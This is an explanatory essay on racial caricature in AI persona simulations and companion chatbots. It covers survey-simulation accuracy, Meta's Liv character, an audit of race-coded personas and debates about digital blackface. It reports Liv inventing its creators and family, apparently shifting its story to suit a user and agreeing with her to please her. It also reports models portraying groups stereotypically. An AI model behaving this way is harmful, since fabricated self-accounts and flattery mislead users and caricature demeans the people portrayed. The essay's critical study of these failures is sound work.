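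Park and colleagues had an AI interview each participant for roughly two hours about their life and views. They then tested how often a simulation of each participant matched the participant's own answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

| Information given to the model | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
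| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The demographic personas hardly improved on always choosing the sample's most common answer, which would have matched 59.3% of the time. The combined version also restored some of the missing variety, raising the standard deviation from 70% to 87% of the human figure. Its answers matched the real person slightly more often than they matched the demographic stereotype, whereas simulations from the short self-descriptions leaned strongly toward the stereotype. The combined version didn't remove any of the eight measured distortions, and it still overestimated experimental effects by a median factor of 4.9. Interviews alone made accuracy slightly more uneven between racial groups.

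The two teams' results conflict less than they appear to. In their interviews, Park's participants directly answered about one in ten of the questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. Peng's outcomes came from new studies that often had little to do with participants' earlier answers. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also finds twins most defensible when the prompt contains plenty of information relevant to the trait. A two-hour interview about someone's life would probably help more with a survey about religion than with one about laptops.

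**Documentation.** Researchers can publish their prompts, name the model and say who designed the personas. Gunjan and colleagues recommend documenting prompts and models as part of their audit method. In their own study, knowing that the *Roe v. Wade* prompts used legal language gives readers a possible explanation for that odd result. None of these studies tested whether documentation reduces caricature. Naming the designers lets members of a group see when no one from the group wrote the personas, though it doesn't change the model's answers.

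A human comparison sample is the most dependable safeguard, but the researcher has to compare each group separately. In the invented survey, comparing overall averages would reveal no error, while comparing age groups would show that the older personas were 0.2 points too favorable to the library and the younger ones 0.2 points too unfavorable. Subtracting those errors removes the false divide between the age groups, but it doesn't restore the variation within each group or correct the correlations between opinions.

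The human sample also has to be large enough. With 50 people in each age group and a standard deviation of 1.2, the measured gap between the groups has a standard error of 0.24, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.4.

Statisticians can combine a small human sample with many simulated answers. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when this improves precision and how to divide a budget between the two. The benefit depends on how well the simulation predicts individuals. With the best possible weighting and unlimited simulated answers, a correlation of *r* between simulated and real answers lets *n* people give the same precision as *n* / (1 − *r*²) people without simulation. For 100 people, that is equivalent to about 104 at the twins' correlation of 0.20, and would be about 196 at 0.70.

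### Harm to the finding and harm to the group

A simulated survey can be wrong without harming any particular group. If personas of every age overstate their bus use by the same amount, the city buys too many buses, but it isn't misled about how older people differ from other residents. The false divide over the library, by contrast, gives the city a reason to treat older residents as a bloc.

Errors can also fall mainly on certain groups. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports that Pew's digital twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Because Black adults are a minority of the sample, errors about them might barely change a national average but would have a much larger effect on a report on Black opinion.

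Groups can lose out even when the finding is correct. Hu and colleagues warn that replacing people with simulations takes away marginalized communities' opportunities to shape decisions that affect them. An older resident taking a real survey can say that the question is badly worded, or that she wants a bench at the bus stop. The city's personas might predict her score of 3 exactly, but the city still wouldn't learn that she wants a bench.

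Correcting the figures doesn't correct what the personas wrote, either. The city could remove the false age gap from its report and still quote a 70-year-old persona about her lonely Sundays, even though no resident said those words. Readers may remember that quote longer than the averages.

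## What caricature does to users and communities in role-play products

In a role-play product, unlike in a simulated survey, people talk to the persona directly. The persona may have a name, a face and an invented family, as Meta's character Liv did.

### Liv

Meta introduced 28 AI characters with their own profiles in September 2023. One of them, Liv, was described in its Instagram bio as a "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". The characters attracted few users, and 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook* calls them "a colossal failure". Meta had removed most of them by summer 2024, according to Ammon News' *Meta is killing off its own AI-powered Instagram and Facebook profiles*.

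In late December 2024, a Meta executive told the *Financial Times* that he expected AI accounts to exist on the company's platforms much as people's accounts do. Users looked for the surviving AI characters, and most disliked them. Common Dreams' *'Genuinely Weird' and 'WTF'* collects some of the reactions.

On January 3, 2025, the columnist Karen Attiah, who is Black, sent Liv some questions. She published the exchange in the Washington Post as *I talked to Meta's Black AI character. Here's what she told me* (2025). Liv called her "gorgeous" and invited her to "spill the tea", or share the gossip. It said its mother was white, with Irish and Polish ancestry, and its father was African American. But when Attiah asked how it celebrated its African American heritage, it mentioned soul food at Juneteenth and Kwanzaa and added that "my mom's fried chicken and collard greens are famous", attributing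 the dishes to the parent it had described as white.

Attiah then asked who had created Liv. It listed ten white men, a white woman and an Asian man, led by a "Dr. Rachel Kim". Many people repeated this answer, but a language model can't reliably report who built it, and Attiah warns readers not to take the answer as fact. Liv also told other users different stories about its family. In one it was Ethiopian and Italian. It told the journalist Parker Molloy that it had grown up in an Italian American home and picked up AAE from its wife "and her squad".

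Attiah suspected that Liv had guessed she wasn't white and changed its story to suit her. Liv said it had when she asked, but it also agreed with most of her other criticisms. Perhaps nobody had written a family for the character, so the model invented a new one in each conversation. A few screenshots aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. That would have required asking Liv the same questions many times, in the writing styles of different users.

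Liv's profile disappeared while Attiah was still chatting with it. Meta said it was removing the accounts to fix a bug that stopped people from blocking them (Fortune, 2025), but Attiah recalls in NPR's *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'* (2025) that the chatbot's replies attributed its deletion to her criticism.

### Was Liv a mock register?

Attiah's column calls Liv "digital blackface" and "a chameleon-like minstrelsy". Liv's grammar gives little support for the comparison with minstrelsy, because its published replies to Attiah are in Standard English and a count of dialect features would have found almost nothing. The most obvious borrowing is "spill the tea", which came out of Black drag culture and has since spread widely online.

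What Liv talked about is better evidence. Many Black families serve fried chicken on Juneteenth, but Americans have also used the dish in jokes about Black people since the days of minstrel shows. Readers can understand Liv's answer without that stereotype, but many will think of it anyway.

Attiah also asked about the white side of the family. Liv listed corned beef and cabbage on St. Patrick's Day, then pierogies and babka at Easter. This answer uses the same formula of a holiday and some dishes, and a Polish American might find it just as trite. But few readers connect babka with a demeaning picture of Polish people, whereas the other answer evoked an old insult.

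Attiah's question also invited this kind of answer, since anyone who describes how they celebrate their heritage will probably mention food. A question unrelated to heritage, such as one about a broken phone, would have been more revealing. The greeting and the bio are stronger evidence of caricature because nobody had asked about race yet. Attiah had already guessed from the bio that Liv would be full of fake "sass", so she wasn't judging Liv blind.

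Other chatbots have similarly combined stereotyped topics with standard grammar. In a brief test for *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Blackface*, a student project at the University of Edinburgh, Lauren Sims asked ChatGPT and Gemini to talk like an African American man. Both mentioned basketball, Kendrick Lamar and J. Cole, but neither omitted a copula or used a double negative.

### An audit of race-coded companions

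Liv was one character, and most of what the public knows about it comes from a few days of screenshots. In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined companions more systematically by testing "race-coded" personas, which are given an explicit race in the prompt. (This is a different team from the one that compared personas with outsiders' imitations.)

The researchers used three small models: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and the open-weight models Ministral-14B and Qwen 3.5-9B. Each model played 300 personas, one for each combination of five races, two genders, three income levels and ten age bands. As each persona, the model answered two questionnaires that psychologists designed for people. The Buss-Perry Aggression Questionnaire has 29 statements, such as "If somebody hits me, I hit back", with total scores from 29 to 145. The Submissive Behavior Scale has 16, such as "I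 continue to apologize for minor mistakes", with total scores from 16 to 80.

A regression then estimated how much race changed each score when income and age stayed the same. The table shows how many points higher or lower each group of men scored than white men. Differences marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

| Men | Aggression, GPT-5-nano | Aggression, Ministral | Aggression, Qwen | Submissiveness, GPT-5-nano | Submissiveness, Ministral | Submissiveness, Qwen |
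|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | −10.3 | +9.2 | +1.5 (n.s.) | +5.9 | +11.8 | +5.0 |
| Black | +1.1 (n.s.) | +21.3 | +7.7 | −0.8 (n.s.) | +3.4 | −0.2 (n.s.) |
| Hispanic | −0.2 (n.s.) | +24.6 | +9.5 | +0.8 (n.s.) | +7.9 | +3.5 |
| Indigenous | +3.0 (n.s.) | +32.5 | +10.3 | +0.2 (n.s.) | +7.2 | +3.3 |

All three models portrayed Asian men as more submissive than white men. Wang and colleagues suggest that the association is so common in training text that it persists despite what each developer does afterward. The two open-weight models also portrayed Black, Hispanic and Indigenous men as more aggressive, but GPT-5-nano did not.

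GPT-5-nano looks less even-handed once women are included. Summing the published coefficients puts its Black women 6.1 points above its white women on aggression, its Hispanic women 5.1 points above them and its Indigenous women 9.7 points above them. Wang and colleagues describe this model as showing almost no racial differences in aggression, which is true only of the men, excluding Asian men. The evidence that race worked differently for women is borderline (joint test, p = 0.066). Still, GPT-5-nano, which seemed to have the fewest stereotypes of the models, may reproduce the stereotype of the hostile Black woman.

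#### Ministral's mild white persona

Ministral's large gaps come mostly from its white personas. This table shows the predicted aggression scores, averaged over gender, income and age.

| | GPT-5-nano | Ministral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 96.9 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Asian | 89.1 | 84.0 | 97.4 |
| Black | 100.5 | 97.1 | 103.2 |
| Hispanic | 99.4 | 97.2 | 103.3 |
| Indigenous | 103.3 | 108.2 | 106.9 |

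Ministral's Black personas were less aggressive than those of the other two models, but it had the widest gap between Black and white personas. If its white personas had scored 95, roughly what they scored in the other models, the gap would have been about 2 points instead of 21. The Indigenous personas would still have stood out, at 13 points.

It isn't obvious which scores a developer should change. No people filled in the questionnaires for this study, so the mild white persona could be the realistic one. The models also use the scale differently. GPT-5-nano, for example, almost never picked the middle rating on aggression, so a score of 97 may not mean exactly the same thing for every model.

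Income had a more consistent effect than race. In every model, lower-income personas scored 8 to 13 points higher on aggression than middle-income ones and were more submissive. Wang and colleagues read this odd combination as a general picture of low status. Qwen's aggression scores warrant the most caution, because only a third of their variation came from differences between personas and the rest was noise between runs.

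#### What a questionnaire can't show about speech

The prompt allowed only five fixed ratings as answers, so the audit contains no conversation. It can't show whether a persona would threaten anyone, apologize too much, misuse habitual "be" or begin every message with "yo". A persona who claims to hit back when hit might be gentle in conversation, and one who denies it might talk like a stereotypical gangster.

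The ratings show what a model associates with a label. The audit used plain labels, which Lutz and colleagues found more likely to produce stereotypes than names or interviews, whereas a companion usually has a name and may also have a long profile. To test whether the ratings match how the personas speak, researchers could have the same personas complain about a late delivery, then ask people who don't know the assigned race how aggressive or submissive each one sounds.

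### What twelve users wanted

Wang and colleagues also interviewed 12 American adults who used AI companions. Five were Asian, four Black, one Black and white, one white and one Hispanic. Each created a companion by choosing its name, race and gender, then talked to two versions of it without knowing how they differed. Chatbot A had instructions to play its assigned race and "naturally bring it up in conversation", while chatbot B had instructions not to take on any race, even if the user asked.

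Only one participant preferred chatbot A, which wrote lines such as "Growing up as an Asian woman, I've learned to balance gratitude with boundaries". One participant called such references "forced".

Several of the same people still expected a race-coded companion to differ from an ordinary chatbot. One complained that chatbot B made no attempt at cultural alignment and asked for something subtle in between. Another expected only small touches, such as certain foods or sports. A third described the problem of individuation from the user's side: they didn't want too much stereotyping but worried that without it, "it's hard to distinguish between different kinds of personas".

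Some participants even thought that chatbot B played the chosen race better, although it wasn't playing any race. They had picked the race on the previous screen and apparently read it into the chatbot's replies. So a companion may need very little racial signaling to satisfy its user, and the user's satisfaction is poor evidence that the portrayal is accurate.

Participants gave two main reasons for wanting a companion of a particular race. Many wanted someone like themselves. One Asian participant, for example, would have liked an Asian father to comfort him after a bad day. Others wanted a companion of another race to give them an outsider's view. The second use is riskier, because a user who turns to a Black companion to learn what Black people think is poorly equipped to notice its mistakes.

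Users may want a companion that fits a stereotype. One participant thought of Black men as tougher, and another described the Asians he had met as polite rather than frank. A Black participant was frustrated that his companion didn't defend itself, because he felt Black people always do.

Twelve people are too few to show how common any of these wishes are, and most of them had never given a companion a race before. The comparison was also unfair because chatbot A was instructed to raise race whatever the subject, which is close to asking for a caricature. A fairer test would have compared chatbot B with one that had a race, a family and a job but mentioned them only when they were relevant.

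### Insults to users and lessons for outsiders

The harm to users is the easiest to see. A person looking for company gets a crude imitation of their own family. Surveys in which most AAE speakers preferred a standard English chatbot suggest that the risk is real, but they covered brief encounters with assistants, whereas people confide in companions. On NPR, Attiah worried that someone struggling with being Black or queer might grow attached to a bot that declares its own existence harmful, as Liv did. The interviews lasted an hour each, so they can't show the effects of months of talking to such a bot.

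Caricature may teach outsiders something false without offending them. For example, in November 2025, when a government shutdown cut off SNAP food benefits, people used OpenAI's video generator Sora to make clips of Black women boasting about selling their benefits. Tate, reporting for the Defender Network, describes one woman's speech as exaggerated AAE. Fox News presented the clip as real and quoted the woman.

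*AI Accounts Are Inventing Fake Black History and Teaching It to Millions* (Greene, 2026) describes another of the invented women, who complained about supporting seven children by seven men. Greene points out that white Americans make up 37% of the 42 million people who receive SNAP.

These clips closely fit Hill's account of mock language, because they work only for viewers who already know the "welfare queen" stereotype. The developer of a companion product presumably doesn't want to evoke such a stereotype, but its customers may be no better at checking a portrayal than Fox's editors were. The episode shows that a caricature can pass as news, but not how many viewers changed their opinion of anyone.

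Tate also describes videos that aren't meant to pass as real. The "Bigfoot Baddie" accounts show gorillas with blonde wigs and long nails who talk in exaggerated AAE. The scholar Safiya Noble calls the result "an automated caricature".

### Digital blackface and consent

Critics call much of this material digital blackface. *AI-generated videos could worsen racism on the internet, experts say* (Black Explosion News, 2025) reports Merriam-Webster's definition, which covers non-Black people who create or use digital depictions of Black people to express or represent themselves. The definition is broad enough to include both a reaction GIF and a record company's artist.

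One such artist was FN Meka, a virtual rapper produced by a white man and an Asian man. The AI-written lyrics described police brutality and used the N-word, as Sims recounts, and a Black performer called Kyle the Hooligan supplied the voice. His involvement didn't answer the complaint that others had created the character to profit from Black culture, and Capitol Records dropped the act after the objections began.

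The same objection keeps coming up as generated music spreads. *The AI Music 'Revolution' Is Getting Stranger by the Day* (Monaheng, 2026) lists digital blackface among musicians' current concerns, along with fraud and the copyright lawsuits against the music generators Suno and Udio.

#### Emma

On November 9, 2026, the Seattle company Nuance Labs released Emma, a video persona with a Black woman's face that reacts while the user is still talking. Critics soon called it digital blackface, as Selena Hill reported in *Critics Call Nuance Labs' AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface* (2026).

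Emma's face and voice come from the actress Courtney Goffney, who auditioned for the part and licensed her likeness. Goffney sounds pleased with the result in her interview with Skinner, *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral*, but she wants people to understand that she and Emma are "completely separate". Jalloh (2026), in *Emma AI and Digital Blackface*, accepts that Goffney consented and was paid. She asks who at the company decided that the face should be Black, and notes that the company hasn't answered.

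The case shows that a company can take care to avoid caricature and still be accused of appropriation. *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (Nuance Labs, 2026) argues that averaging many people's expressions gives a muted face, while optimizing for a label such as "joy" gives "a cartoon", so the company modeled Emma on how one woman listens and reacts. This is a sensible way to avoid exaggeration, but Jalloh's question is about who made the decisions, and embedding scores and dialect counts can't answer it.

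Individual consent also has limits. Jalloh points out that a license covers what the actress agreed to at the time, not what her face may be made to say in two years or after someone buys the company.

#### Can anyone license a dialect?

Nobody owns African American English (AAE), so a company can't get permission to use it as it can for a person's face. *White Noise* (Martino, 2023), a thesis on companies and social media, uses a definition of linguistic appropriation from Jane Hill's later work. Under that definition, speakers take resources from another group's language and then try to deny them to that group.

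His clearest example is "on fleek", a phrase coined by Kayla Lewis, a Black user of the video app Vine. In 2014 the retailer Forever 21 put it on a T-shirt without her consent and without crediting or paying her. This case is easy because the phrase, unlike habitual "be", has a known author.

Words also move between groups constantly. In 2020 the white TikTok creator Brittany Tomlinson defended expressions such as "period" as internet culture, then apologized after Black users objected. She had a point that the words had spread widely, but that doesn't show where they came from. A rule against all borrowing would be unworkable, and it would also forbid the speech of the white woman in Sweetland's study, whose neighbors accepted the way she talked.

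The complaint is much stronger when a company makes money from a variety whose speakers are penalized for using it. If a firm sold a "sassy" companion that speaks AAE while its hiring software marked down applicants who write in AAE, it would be doing what Hill describes, taking the language while penalizing the people it came from.

In June 2026, TikTok and Instagram were taking steps to remove AI influencers that appeared to use Black women's content without consent, according to Selena Hill's *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women* (2026). An earlier investigation, summarized in Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026), found more than 100 accounts, run from 34 countries, that posted sexual AI-generated images of Black women.

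### Who is speaking?

Liv's bio and a pinned post identified it as an AI managed by Meta. But its account also showed generated pictures of a girl in a ballet costume and a scene at an ice rink, according to EDGE Media Network's *Meta's AI Chatbots, Now Being Deleted, Included a 'Black Queer Momma'*. A user could know that Liv was software and still not know who had decided what a Black queer mother should sound like, and when Attiah asked, the model apparently invented a person.

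Labeling a companion as AI addresses only part of the deception. When a companion begins an opinion with "As a Black woman," it offers as a reason to believe the opinion an experience that nobody had. The people who built or wrote the character are responsible for that claim, but the user usually can't see who they are.

### The risk of erasure

When NPR's interviewer asked Attiah whether she wanted AI personas to be diverse, she replied that she would "prefer humans". A company could partly follow that preference by not letting its companions speak as members of any racial or ethnic group.

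Wang and colleagues warn that treating every group the same can also do harm. They borrow a distinction between invariance, where a system behaves the same way for every group, and adaptation, where its behavior varies. An invariant companion may avoid stereotypes, but it gives every character the default voice, so the Asian father would sound like everybody else. The researchers call this erasure because it denies what is particular to a group's culture and experience.

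The argument is fairly weak when a company invents the character. Black users lost little when Meta deleted Liv, which hardly anyone had been talking to. The argument is much stronger when a user asks for the character. Suppose a Black woman asks for a companion who talks like her aunt and is refused, while her neighbor asks for an English butler and gets one. She could reasonably conclude that the company regards her family's speech as a problem. Writers would also lose something, including the participant who used companions to develop characters for her fiction.

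Erasure is harder to measure than insult because users can't post screenshots of a voice they were never offered. The interviews don't settle the matter either, because participants preferred the chatbot without a race when the only alternative was one that had to keep mentioning its race.

### Four design options

A company that wants to sell companions of various backgrounds without producing another Liv could let users decide how the companion talks, pay members of the community to write it, choose more careful defaults, or disclose more about where the character comes from.

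Letting users choose works well for people who want a companion from their own background. Participants in the interviews wanted the companion to ask about their preferences rather than guess. Guessing from the way someone types is a bad idea, and one participant feared that a companion would infer his race and tailor its answers to it. But user choice doesn't protect the people portrayed, because a man who asks for a submissive Asian girlfriend will be happy with the stereotype. The company could therefore offer settings for slang, formality and humor, but decline to treat "submissive" as part of being Asian.

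Community authorship addresses both accuracy and money. Writers who grew up with a variety could create a particular person, get credit and a share of the revenue, and keep the right to withdraw the character. Attiah doubts that hiring more Black creators to make better Black bots is the answer, and FN Meka shows that adding a Black performer at the end isn't enough. The writers need a say in whether the character should exist. The model will also generate replies they didn't write, so the company would have to pay them to read batches of real output. No group of writers can consent on behalf of everyone who speaks AAE.

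Defaults matter most because many users never open the settings. A sensible default would give the companion the same family history for every user and let race come up when it is relevant to the conversation. The companion would speak Standard English even after the user picked a race, but users who want dialect could turn it on.

Disclosure is easy to add, and every product should have it. Wang and colleagues suggest telling users that a racial persona doesn't represent a community and labeling its upbringing as fiction. The company could also publish who wrote the character, so that the model can answer Attiah's question truthfully instead of making up a Dr. Kim. But an honest label didn't make Liv less insulting, and labels easily get lost when people share clips.

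The company could write the disclosures and change the defaults in a few weeks, but finding and paying good writers would take much longer. If it can't afford the writers, it would do better to leave out the race menu and let users describe a particular person, such as a retired nurse from Detroit who teases people about their cooking. A description like this would leave the model fewer details to invent, though it would still fill in some of them with stereotypes.
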